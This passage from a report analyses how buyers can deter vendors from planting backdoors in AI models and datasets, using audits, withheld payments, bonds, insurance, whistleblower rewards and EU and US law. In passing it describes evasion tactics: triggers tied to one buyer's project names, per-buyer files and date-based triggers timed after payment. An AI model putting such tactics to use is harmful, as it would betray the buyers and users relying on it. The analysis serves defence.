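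Buyers who keep their results to themselves get little from this. Each has a 6 per cent chance of catching the backdoor, so the vendor earns an average of €700,000 from each of them. Suppose instead that the ten buyers use the same scanner but share their results. If any of them finds a backdoor, all ten reject the model and impose the €4 million fine, which economists call a collective penalty. Under this arrangement, the vendor loses an average of about €950,000 per buyer.

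Sharing results also tempts each buyer to leave the testing to the others. The table compares three arrangements in the running example, for buyers who use the same scanner, can't commit to an audit rate and don't receive the fines.

| Arrangement | Testing | Vendor plants | Average loss per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each buyer acts alone | Each tests 33% of models | 0.33% | €33,300 |
| Buyers test separately and share results | Each tests 4% of models | 0.48% | €39,200 |
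| Buyers run one test and split the cost | They test 33% of models | 0.033% | €3,300 |

Buyers who share test results but not the cost of testing end up worse off than if they had kept the results secret. A buyer's test helps it only if nobody else has tested the same model, so backdoors have to be more common before a test is worth €20,000. Splitting the cost as well leaves the buyers better off. Each pays only €2,000 for a test that fully protects it, so the group is willing to keep testing even when backdoors are a tenth as common as they would be if each buyer acted alone.

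Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues (2018) reach a similar conclusion about factory safety in *Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty*. Their work responds to the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, after which two groups of clothing retailers set up common safety schemes. In their model, two buyers choose how thoroughly to audit a supplier, and the supplier chooses how likely it is to comply.

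Joint audits with a collective penalty always raise compliance compared with independent audits. Separate audits with shared results can lower it when audits are cheap and compliance is expensive for the supplier, because each buyer relies on the other to audit. In one example with a moderately expensive audit, the paper's formulas give compliance of 39 per cent with independent audits, 47 per cent with shared results and 56 per cent with joint audits. When audits cost a tenth as much, the figures are 86, 85 and 93 per cent.

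Sharing results does less harm in Caro and colleagues' model than in the table, partly because the cost of an audit rises faster than its thoroughness, so two buyers save money by each doing a little. The supplier earns least under joint audits, but the buyers can afford to compensate it if the damage to each buyer exceeds the supplier's cost of full compliance.

### A backdoor aimed at one buyer

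Caro and colleagues assume that the supplier is equally safe for both buyers, which is reasonable for a factory building. But a vendor of AI models can plant a backdoor for just one buyer, for instance by sending that buyer a different file. In a group of ten, the other nine buyers test clean copies and find nothing. If the targeted buyer relies on the group and tests only 4 per cent of its models, the backdoor is worth an average of €880,000 to the vendor.

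Buyers can catch this trick by comparing digital fingerprints of their files, which costs almost nothing. But the vendor can also send everyone the same file with a trigger that only one buyer will use, such as the name of an internal project. A scanner that analyses the weights may still find the backdoor, whoever runs the test. Other buyers who search for triggers in their own typical inputs won't find it, and they have less reason to pay for the search because the backdoor wouldn't harm them.

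Buyers of the same model can therefore share general tests, but a buyer that may be a target needs its own tests for triggers tied to its business. If a vendor builds an adapter for one customer, that customer has no other buyers to share the testing with.

### Who should pay the tester

A group of buyers could hire an independent tester or ask vendors to pay for a certificate. A vendor that chooses and pays its own tester will prefer a lenient one. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy for this in Gujarat, India, where factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions.

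The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. About half kept the usual system and paid their own auditors, on average about 24,000 rupees. That was less than a proper audit of most of these factories would have cost, which suggests some auditors didn't take all the measurements. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy, with the most accurate half of auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

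Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the repeat visits found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors.

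The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest factories cut theirs. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from honest reports.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat visits and accuracy bonuses together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support one another. Higher pay, for example, does little if nobody checks the work and a factory can still bribe its auditor.

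Buyers of AI components could copy most of this by paying testers from a common fund and assigning them at random. Repeat tests would be less useful than in Gujarat, where so many factories broke the limits that a repeat visit could easily expose an auditor who had measured nothing. Suppose one component in 300 has a backdoor, and a tester clears 1,000 components without examining them. If the buyers retested 200 of those, they would find only 0.4 backdoors on average, and an honest tester could have missed those too. The buyers would learn more by secretly adding backdoored components of their own to the batch, as described earlier, and basing the tester's bonus on how many it finds.

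## Deferred payment, bonds and lost future business

Many vendors of AI components couldn't pay the fines calculated so far. Lawyers call someone who can't pay what a court awards "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause an accident. Liability of $100,000 affects his decisions no more than liability of $30,000, because he would lose everything he has either way.

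The fine in the deterrence condition is therefore the smaller of what the contract demands and what the buyer can collect. Suppose the buyer in the running example can collect only €0.5 million. To deter the vendor, the buyer would have to detect a backdoor with a probability of two thirds. Its test has a sensitivity of 0.6, so even testing everything would not be enough, and writing a larger fine into the contract would not help.

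Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish vendors that disappear from vendors that can't pay. If a vendor has a 50% chance of disappearing before the buyer collects, doubling the fine keeps the expected fine the same, provided the vendor can pay the doubled amount.

Limited wealth also weakens the incentive to check for other people's backdoors. Shavell finds that this problem is smaller under fault-based liability, because proper care then removes the liability rather than just making it less likely. In the earlier example of a €50,000 check on outside datasets, the fine had to be at least €8.33 million under a fault-based rule and €16.67 million under strict liability, so a vendor with €10 million would do the check only under the fault-based rule. Shavell's model treats care as effort that costs no money. MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem*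 (2002) questions his ranking of the two rules when care does cost money, as this check does.

### Deferred payment

Instead of trying to collect money from a vendor afterwards, the buyer can hold back part of the price. Suppose it withholds an amount w until a discovery period ends. An honest vendor eventually receives w. A vendor that plants a backdoor receives w and the gain b if the buyer doesn't detect it, and otherwise loses both and pays the fine F. Planting is unprofitable if

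p(F + w) ≥ (1 − p)b,

where p is the detection probability. With €0.5 million collectable and €1.5 million withheld, p has to reach one third, so the buyer must test 56 per cent of components.

The buyer can't withhold more than the price, which is zero for a free model. If the component costs €100,000, withholding the full payment lowers the required detection probability only from 0.67 to 0.625, which is still too high to achieve.

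Babich and Tang (2012), in *Managing Opportunistic Supplier Product Adulteration*, compare three ways for a manufacturer to deal with suppliers who may adulterate their products. The manufacturer can pay after a waiting period if customers have discovered no adulteration, pay at once if the product passes an inspection, or combine the two. They find that deferred payment can deter suppliers completely, while inspection can't, and that combining them never does better than the better of the two alone.

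The commitment problem described earlier is a likely reason that inspection is weak. Once suppliers are honest, the buyer has no reason to keep inspecting. But customers will notice some defects even if the buyer breaks its promise to test.

Deferred payment isn't always the better choice. According to Babich and Tang, that depends on how much inspection costs relative to its accuracy, how liable the buyer is for adulterated products, and how much a supplier saves by adulterating. It also depends on how the gap between the buyer's and supplier's financing rates compares with the speed at which customers discover defects. They prefer deferred payment when either the incentive to adulterate or the harm is small. A backdoor may do €10 million of damage before users discover it, which is a reason not to rely on deferred payment alone.

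### How long to wait

Using a product sometimes reveals problems that a test misses. *A case study of melamine as a counterfeit food product additive* describes how a Chinese manufacturer added melamine to wheat gluten, the same trick used in the milk scandal described earlier. The gluten went into pet food, and consumer complaints prompted internal testing. A dormant backdoor gives users nothing to complain about, so the buyer may take much longer to discover it.

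Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year that someone discovers a backdoor that is still in use. A vendor caught this late has already made its €1 million, so having €2 million at stake deters it only if the chance of discovery reaches one half. Without any tests, reaching that chance takes 3.1 years. If the buyer also tests a third of components on delivery, a 25 per cent chance of later discovery is enough, which takes 1.3 years.

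Delaying payment is expensive because honest vendors need the money. If a vendor borrows at 10 per cent and the buyer at 4 per cent, the buyer can compensate the vendor by paying 10 per cent interest on the €1.5 million it withholds. The net cost is 6 per cent, or €90,000 a year. Withholding the money for 1.3 years and testing a third of components costs about €123,000 per component. Testing 56 per cent of components and releasing the money after a month costs about €19,000 per component.

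In the running example, the buyer should therefore withhold payment only until its tests are finished. A long wait makes sense when tests are poor. At a sensitivity of 0.2, the detection probability stays below one third even if the buyer tests everything, and the buyer also has to wait 1.3 years, at a total cost of about €136,000.

*Sourcing with Deferred Payment and Inspection under Supplier Product Adulteration Risk* finds that a buyer's best contract may defer all of the payment or only part of it, depending on how strongly the supplier is tempted to adulterate the product and how quickly information about defects accumulates.

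A vendor that knows the payment date can also choose a trigger that can't appear before then. The Lazarus demonstration described earlier used a change of date as a trigger. Waiting for symptoms of such a backdoor only postpones the vendor's gain. At 10 per cent interest, €1 million in three years is worth about €750,000 today, so the delay lowers the share of components the buyer must test from 56 to 46 per cent. That saves about €2,000 in tests but costs €270,000 in financing.

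Deferred payment also carries a risk for vendors, because the buyer may never pay. Troya-Martinez (2017), in *Self-Enforcing Trade Credit*, studies suppliers who sell on credit without a formal contract and can punish a missed payment only by suspending trade for a while. A small AI vendor has little power over a large customer that way, and a buyer that holds €1.5 million has a motive to falsely report a backdoor. An independent party should therefore hold the money and release it on the agreed date unless someone proves there is a backdoor.

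### Bonds and insurance

A bond is money that the vendor deposits before delivery and forfeits if the buyer proves a backdoor. A bond of €1.5 million has the same effect on the deterrence condition as withholding €1.5 million, but its size doesn't depend on the component's price, so it works for cheap or free components. It also works for an anonymous vendor, because the buyer doesn't have to find the vendor to collect.

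A vendor with €0.5 million can't deposit €1.5 million. A guarantor could provide the money for a fee, and would have good reason to investigate the vendor first. But the vendor would still risk only what the guarantor could recover from it, so the guarantee protects the buyer without making dishonesty more costly to the vendor.

Shavell makes a similar objection to minimum asset requirements. He imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but is so unlikely to that the expected loss is only about $100,000. Requiring owners to have $2 million would exclude people who could easily pay $100,000, some of whom would have run the plant fairly carefully. A bond for AI vendors would exclude most hobbyists and academic groups, including nearly everyone who gives models away.

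Insurance spreads the cost of fines, so a vendor needs only enough money for the premium. It suits vendors who might unknowingly pass on a backdoor. Suppose 2 per cent of a vendor's components contain a backdoor, the buyer finds 30 per cent of these, and the vendor owes the harm-based fine of €33.3 million each time. The expected liability is €200,000 per component, or €100,000 if the vendor does the €50,000 check. An insurer that can verify the check will reduce the premium by €100,000, so the vendor will do the check. If the insurer can't tell who checks, the premium stays the same and a fully insured vendor saves €50,000 by skipping the check.

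Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they can't. An insurer can probably verify that a vendor ran a particular scanner, but would find it harder to judge whether the vendor took the scanner's warnings seriously.

Few poor vendors would buy this insurance voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium covers losses they would never have had to pay. In Shavell's earlier model, people with few enough assets therefore buy no insurance, and risk-neutral people buy none if their assets are less than the possible loss. The buyer of a model or dataset would have to make insurance a condition of sale.

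The insurance policy should also exclude backdoors that the vendor itself planted. Otherwise the vendor could keep the gain and leave the insurer to pay the fine.

A small vendor that can't afford a bond or a premium could still sell through a larger firm. Choi and Peitz (2016), in *You Are Judged by the Company You Keep*, analyse how a supplier of unknown quality can enter a market by selling through a firm with an established reputation. If that firm accepts liability for the vendor's components, the buyer has someone who can pay. According to Shavell, extending liability to another party in this way reduces risk only to the extent that this party can control what the original one does, and a reseller that merely relabels files has little control.

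### Lost future business

A vendor that expects to keep selling also has future profits to lose. Suppose it earns a profit of m per period from the buyer, and the buyer never deals with it again after proving a backdoor. The discount factor δ is the value today of €1 of profit in the next period. The lost profits are then worth δm/(1 − δ), and the deterrence condition becomes

p(F + δm/(1 − δ)) ≥ (1 − p)b.

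With m = €0.2 million and δ = 0.9, the future business is worth €1.8 million. If the buyer can collect a fine of €0.5 million, p has to reach 0.30. The table compares this with the other arrangements.

| What the vendor can lose, besides the gain | Total | Detection probability needed | Share of components to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collectable fine | €0.5 million | 0.67 | No share is enough |
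| Fine and €1.5 million withheld or in a bond | €2.0 million | 0.33 | 56% |
| Fine and future business | €2.3 million | 0.30 | 51% |
| All of these | €3.8 million | 0.21 | 35% |

Future business is worth less to a vendor that might not get it. If there is a 20 per cent chance each period that the buyer will switch suppliers anyway, δ falls to 0.72 and the future business is worth only €0.51 million. The buyer then has to test 83 per cent of components.

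For a vendor about to leave the market, δ is zero and the only penalty left is the €0.5 million fine. Even if the buyer tests everything, the vendor can plant a backdoor in its last delivery and profit on average. The same applies to a firm close to bankruptcy, or to a manager about to sell the firm. Buyers often can't tell that a vendor is leaving, so they should always have some payment withheld or a bond in place to cover what may be the last delivery.

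Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask what could keep sellers honest if no court enforced contracts. They assume that customers tell each other about every firm that cheats and never buy from it again. Even so, firms always cheat at the ordinary competitive price, because that price just covers their costs and leaves no future profit to lose. To keep firms honest, customers have to pay a premium large enough that the future profits are worth more than the gain from cheating once.

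Paying such a premium in order to test less can cost the buyer more than it saves. In the running example, the vendor needs a profit of about €204,000 per period to stay honest if the buyer tests half of the components, and €389,000 if the buyer tests only a third. With one delivery per period, testing a third instead of half saves the buyer about €3,300 on tests but adds €185,000 to what it pays the vendor. Future business is a cheap deterrent only when the vendor would earn that profit anyway, for instance because few others can do the work.

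Competition tends to erode such profits as new firms enter. Klein and Leffler argue that sellers then compete by spending on things that would be worthless if they lost their customers, such as brand advertising. This spending works much like a bond, because a firm that cheats can't recover it.

Their argument depends on customers knowing who each seller is, and on cheats being unable to return under a new name. Both assumptions fail on a public repository where anyone can open another account. The argument also requires a limit on how much a cheating firm can expand its sales before customers find out. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a premium large enough to deter cheating exists as long as cheating increases output by less than 20 times. That is a safe assumption for a factory, but perhaps not for a model file that anyone can copy.

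Buyers can make exclusion more costly by acting together. If ten buyers each provide €0.2 million of profit per period and all drop a vendor that plants a backdoor in one of them, the vendor stands to lose €18 million in future business. The targeted buyer then needs to test only 9 per cent of its components. Joint exclusion helps much less against a backdoor that earns the vendor €1 million from each of the ten, because the vendor's gain then grows with the number of buyers as fast as its lost business does.

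Evidence from pollution control is a reason for some caution about replacing fines with other penalties. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution reduced violations statewide by about two thirds the following year, largely because other firms took notice. An additional inspection reduced violations much less, and non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Losing a customer does cost a vendor money, so it may work more like a fine.

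### Audit rates that depend on a vendor's record

A buyer could test vendors rarely while their record is clean and more often once it has caught them planting a backdoor. Harrington proposed such a model in 1988 to explain why firms often obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small. In the model, as described in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), the regulator divides firms into a good group, with few inspections and low fines, and a bad group, with more inspections and higher fines. A firm in the good group that is caught breaking the rules moves to the bad group, and it has some chance of returning if an inspection there finds it complying.

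The chance of returning to the good group gives firms in the bad group an extra reason to comply, so they may comply even when doing so costs more than the expected fine. This effect is called leverage. But the good group is attractive because firms there can get away with breaking the rules. When compliance costs are moderate, the model predicts that firms break the rules in the good group and comply in the bad one.

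Cason and Gangadharan tested the model with 114 students. The good group faced a 20 per cent chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while the bad group faced a 50 per cent chance and a fine of 300. When compliance cost 200, more than the bad group's expected fine of 150, the violation rate in that group was 37 per cent if a compliant participant had a 90 per cent chance of returning to the good group after an inspection. The rate was 49 per cent if that chance was 10 per cent. The model predicted violation rates of zero and 100 per cent, respectively. In the good group, about nine in ten choices were violations under both rules. Leverage therefore reduced violations much less than the model predicted, while participants in the good group cheated almost as often as predicted.

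A regulator may accept that if its aim is to raise average compliance cheaply, but it could leave a buyer worried about backdoors much worse off. Suppose the buyer can collect only €0.5 million, tests 10 per cent of components in the good group and all of them in the bad group, and moves one vendor in ten from the bad group back to the good group after each clean test. With a discount factor of 0.9, the vendor plants a backdoor whenever it is in the good group and never in the bad one. If the buyer tested everything, the vendor would plant a backdoor in every component. Here it plants them in only 62.5 per cent of components, because that is the share of time it spends in the good group. But most of those components go untested, so the average damage per component rises from €4 million to €5.9 million.

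Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results may not hold unless all firms are identical and the regulator knows their costs. A buyer doesn't know what each vendor could earn from a backdoor. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that a regulator needs fewer inspections if it moves firms into the bad group at random. Her scheme has no inspections in the good group, so it would suit a buyer of AI components even less than Harrington's.

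*Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for the high compliance that puzzled Harrington, which is that a regulator tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. A buyer could tolerate late paperwork for this reason, but not a backdoor.

False alarms are a problem when a bad record is permanent. Cason and Gangadharan note that if innocent firms are sometimes found guilty and can never leave the strictest group, every firm eventually ends up in it. If a buyer tests half of all components with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, 92 per cent of honest vendors will have been falsely flagged at least once after 100 deliveries. Permanent exclusion should therefore require a confirmed backdoor.

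A record is more useful for prompting audits of past work than of future work. Cason and Gangadharan discuss laboratory studies of tax in which people complied more when the discovery of one offence led to audits of earlier years rather than later ones. Environmental regulators usually can't check past emissions, but a buyer that keeps a copy of every component can test old deliveries.

Suppose the buyer tests only 20 per cent of components but can collect €4 million for each backdoor, and after finding one it tests every earlier delivery it skipped. The vendor's first backdoor is still worth €400,000 on average. A second is worth only €138,000, because its discovery could expose the first, and a third would cost the vendor €124,000. A vendor that would otherwise plant a backdoor in every delivery therefore stops after two, provided it has enough money for several fines to matter.

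### Vendors who report a backdoor

Even an honest vendor may learn after delivery that an intruder altered its files or that one of its datasets was poisoned. A lower fine for vendors who report themselves can persuade them to disclose the problem without weakening deterrence, if the lower fine equals the full fine multiplied by the chance of detection.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that a discount for self-reporting also saves the authorities the cost of examining those who report, and gives offenders who dislike risk a certain payment instead of an uncertain one. They note that the same reasoning applies to private contracts.

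A vendor with €2 million at stake and a 0.3 probability of detection should forfeit at most €600,000 if it reports a backdoor. The discount for reporting should shrink as detection becomes more likely. Once a lottery has selected the component for testing, the probability of detection is 0.6, and the amount forfeited after reporting can rise to €1.2 million.

A vendor that doesn't suspect a backdoor needs a larger discount on the penalty for reporting one, because it must first pay to look. Suppose 2 per cent of delivered components have a backdoor from upstream, and a fresh check costing €5,000 would find half of them. If the vendor forfeits €600,000 for reporting a backdoor, it gains nothing by looking, since its expected loss from an undiscovered one is also €600,000. The check breaks even only if the penalty for reporting falls to €100,000. A buyer that stands to lose €10 million should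 be willing to offer that reduction.

A dishonest vendor could exploit this discount by planting a backdoor, earning €1 million from it, and then reporting an "upstream compromise" and paying only €100,000. The contract should give the full discount only for reports that arrive before anyone has used the backdoor. The vendor should also have to hand over its records so the buyer can check where the backdoor came from.

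Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why people often fail to report themselves. The discount for reporting may be too small. People may also underestimate the penalty, not realise that they have done anything wrong, or know that they are unlikely to be caught. The last reason applies especially to a vendor with a well-hidden backdoor.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

An employee who knows about a backdoor can expose it even if no test would find it. Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, considers giving the fine to a private party to induce them to discover and report an offence. The buyer could promise part of the fine to any vendor employee who reports a backdoor and can prove it.

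Suppose three employees have to know about a backdoor, and each could collect a €200,000 reward for reporting it. The vendor has to pay each of them at least that much to stay quiet, which uses up €600,000 of its €1 million gain. If the vendor has €2 million at stake, the buyer can then deter it by testing 22 per cent of components instead of 56 per cent. If one person can plant the backdoor alone, the reward doesn't help. It may also tempt an employee to plant a backdoor and then report it, so the buyer should pay only after an investigation has ruled that out.

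## Which vendors the law can fine, and how much

The earlier calculations assumed fines as large as deterrence required, but a buyer can collect only what its contract and the courts allow, and an authority can impose only the penalties a statute authorizes. The table lists the main penalties in the European Union and the United States as of December 2026.

| Penalty | Maximum | Must the vendor be at fault? | In force? | What it reaches |
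|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract damages | The buyer's loss, up to any agreed cap | Usually only to break the cap | Yes | Planted backdoors, and poor security if the contract covers it |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No | Fines start on 11 December 2027 | Both |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, intent or negligence | Yes | Backdoors only indirectly |
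| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation, with no fixed maximum | No | For products marketed after 8 December 2026, once in national law | Both, if they harm a private individual |
| US False Claims Act | Three times the government's loss, plus a sum per claim | Yes, knowledge or recklessness | Yes | Both, if the vendor misled the government to get paid |
| US debarment and exclusion orders | Loss of federal business | For debarment, usually; for exclusion, no | Yes | Both |

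### Contract damages

A vendor that delivers a backdoored component has probably broken its contract, so the buyer can claim damages for its loss. But software contracts often cap the vendor's liability, for instance at the price paid. If the component in the running example costs €100,000 and liability is capped at that price, damages deter the vendor only if the detection probability is at least 91 per cent.

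Many legal systems don't let a vendor use a liability cap to limit what it owes for its own deliberate wrongdoing. German law doesn't let a party exclude liability for intentional harm in advance, and English law doesn't let it do so for its own fraud. But to recover more than the cap, the buyer has to prove that the vendor planted the backdoor or knew about it, which is much harder than proving that the backdoor exists. A buyer should therefore negotiate a separate, higher cap for backdoors that applies regardless of who planted them.

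The contract can also set a fixed fine. English courts won't enforce one that is out of all proportion to the buyer's legitimate interest in getting what it ordered. A €4 million fine on a €100,000 component could look excessive, so the contract should record that a backdoor might cause €10 million in damage.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. The highest fines are for manufacturers who break these requirements or fail to report attacks. Importers and distributors who neglect their own duties face up to €10 million or 2 per cent of turnover, and anyone who gives the authorities misleading information faces up to €5 million or 1 per cent. None of these fines requires intent. When setting the amount, authorities must consider how serious the offence was, how long it lasted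 and how large the firm is.

A product must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. A vendor that planted a backdoor knows about it, so has almost certainly broken this rule. A vendor that unknowingly passed one on may have complied, but could still be fined if its security was inadequate for the risks.

The Act is less clear about which AI components it covers. It defines software as computer code, which hardly describes a dataset, and model weights are a borderline case. The law firm CMS argues in *AI in every product* that a business that builds an AI model into its own product and sells that product under its own name is the product's manufacturer.

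On that reading, the fine for a vendor's backdoor may fall on the buyer. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence over the components they use, including free ones, and the Act's preamble suggests extra security tests as one way to do so. Fining the buyer could reduce planting even if the vendor pays nothing. In the inspection game without commitment, the share of backdoored components depends on the buyer's loss from a missed backdoor. If a missed backdoor also exposed the buyer to an average fine of €5 million, that loss would rise from €10 million to €15 million, and the share would fall from 0.33 to 0.22 per cent.

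The Act will also let authorities audit products through sweeps, which are coordinated checks of whole product categories. Inspectors may buy products under a cover identity during a sweep, so a vendor could not tell their orders from those of ordinary customers.

Little of this applies yet. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). But Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VII*, an annotated copy of the text, shows that the article on penalties applies only from 11 December 2027, so regulators cannot yet fine manufacturers under the Act for failing to report.

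A model on sale before that date may also remain exempt from the security requirements afterwards, unless someone substantially modifies it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, explains that later downloads of the same version don't count as new placements on the market. A vendor could therefore keep distributing a backdoored model released in 2026 for years without facing these fines.

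### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate fines for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many other systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or fails to supply information it requests. Providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The definition of a provider quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* includes those who release models free of charge, so giving a model away doesn't by itself exempt a vendor from fines.

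These duties mainly concern documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, risk assessment and security. None of them directly forbids planting a backdoor. To fine a provider for one, the Commission would have to show, for example, that the provider gave a false account of the model or neglected a serious risk. These duties don't cover a vendor that sells only datasets or narrow classifiers, because it isn't a provider of a general-purpose model.

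### The EU Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive requires manufacturers to pay for damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were at fault. The text published by the Council of the EU (2024) limits these claims to natural persons. The claims cover death, injury, and damage to property or data, except property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used professionally. A patient injured by a backdoored medical product could therefore use the Directive against the vendor, but a company whose credentials were stolen through a backdoor can't.

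The patient could claim from the product's maker and from the vendor of the defective component, and either can be liable for the full amount. This resembles the joint fine discussed earlier, except that the total can't exceed the damage. The product's maker can usually try to recover the money from the vendor, but not if the vendor was a small firm and the contract waived that right.

The Directive also makes a backdoor easier to prove. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect unless the defendant rebuts it. But a manufacturer isn't liable if scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. A vendor that didn't know about the backdoor might use this defence if no practical test could find it.

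According to the recital reproduced by Lexaris, software counts as a product even when customers use it over the internet. Information is not a product, so a dataset sold on its own probably falls outside the Directive. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, usually doesn't cover software run remotely, according to Orrick. This leaves out many buyers who only rent access to a model, and they are the group least able to detect a backdoor.

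The Directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than first published, following the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). But each member state must write the rules into its own law, and many were late. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated August 2026) lists eight states, including Germany and the Netherlands, that had published bills, with Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania further along. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

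### The False Claims Act and US procurement

The US False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government, or causes someone else to. It would cover a vendor that sold an agency a backdoored model while promising that the model met the contract's security terms, if the vendor knew about the backdoor or was reckless in not knowing.

The cases so far concern poor security. On 18 June 2026, the Justice Department announced in *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* that the defence contractor LOGZONE had agreed to pay that amount. LOGZONE had allegedly claimed payment on two Navy contracts while lacking required security controls between May 2021 and March 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026) lists nine settlements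 in cyber-related cases in the 2025 fiscal year, totalling $52 million. They averaged about $5.8 million and together made up less than 1 per cent of everything the government recovered under the False Claims Act that year.

Hogan Lovells (2026) explains that the Justice Department bases its cases on the contract, so a vendor can be liable without any attack or data breach. Likewise, a vendor could be penalized for a backdoor before anyone used it. Most settlements begin with private lawsuits, in which a person, often an employee, sues on the government's behalf and receives a share of the money. That share is a working version of the whistleblower reward described earlier.

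The penalty may still be too small for a cheap component. If the government's loss is the €100,000 price, three times that is €300,000. Ignoring the smaller penalty for each claim, deterring a vendor who gains €1 million would require a detection probability of 77 per cent, which the test in the running example can't reach.

For a vendor that sells to the government, losing that business could cost more than a fine. US agencies can debar a contractor for fraud or other serious misconduct, usually for up to three years. Debarment is meant to protect the government rather than to punish, so a contractor may avoid it by showing that it has fixed the problem.

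Under a 2018 law on supply-chain security, senior officials can also order agencies to exclude a supplier or remove its products. The law's definition of supply-chain risk includes the possibility that someone may "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which describes a backdoor well. Officials have to establish the risk, but they don't have to prove that a particular product contains a backdoor. Exclusion is therefore useful when tests are poor, but a supplier can lose business without having planted anything.

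No penalty for a backdoored model or dataset is widely known, under these laws or any others, so vendors have no precedent for judging how likely one is. This is only weak evidence that none has been imposed, because companies often settle disputes in private.

### From a legal maximum to a detection probability

The deterrence condition shows how often a backdoor would have to lead to the maximum fine to deter a vendor. The larger fine in the table is the Cyber Resilience Act's maximum for a firm with a turnover of €10 billion. The Act's maximum is €15 million or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for firms with a turnover above €600 million.

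| Vendor's gain | €15 million fine, gain lost | €15 million fine, gain kept | €250 million fine, gain lost | €250 million fine, gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 6% | 7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| €10 million | 40% | 67% | 4% | 4% |
| €100 million | 87% | No probability is enough | 29% | 40% |

To deter a vendor that gains €1 million, a buyer whose test has a sensitivity of 0.6 would need to test only about 10 per cent of components. With the same test and a €15 million fine, the buyer can't deter a vendor that gains more than €22.5 million, even by testing every component. An authority usually acts after the damage is done, so the columns in which the vendor keeps its gain are often more realistic.

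These figures assume that the authority always learns of the backdoor and imposes the maximum fine. If it fines only one in five vendors whose backdoors are found by buyers, the expected fine drops to €3 million, and the detection probability needed to deter a vendor who would gain €1 million rises from 6 to 25 per cent. The buyer then has to test 42 per cent of components. A small vendor is also unlikely to face the maximum, because authorities must take its size into account, and it might be unable to pay anyway.

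### Vendors out of reach

An anonymous uploader has no contract with the buyer and no address where an authority could send a fine. The repository that hosted the file is also hard to fine. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself make the host a distributor. The Product Liability Directive can make online platforms liable, but only those where consumers make contracts with traders. If the buyer builds the model into a product, the buyer may be the only party an authority can find.

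Many open-weight releases come from known organisations, but whether the law can fine them depends on how they make money. Orrick explains that free, open-source software generally doesn't count as being on the market under the Cyber Resilience Act. It does count if the organisation charges for it, and it can count if the organisation gives it away to sell other products or services, but adding a donation link doesn't make it count. Organisations that support open-source software without selling it, which the Act calls stewards, have some duties but are exempt from the fines.

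An open-weight model qualifies for the open-source software exemption only if its source code is openly shared and its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. A company that publishes weights under a restrictive licence to attract customers to its paid service may therefore be a manufacturer, but a student who uploads an adapter as a hobby is not. The Product Liability Directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and the False Claims Act doesn't apply when nobody asks the government for money.

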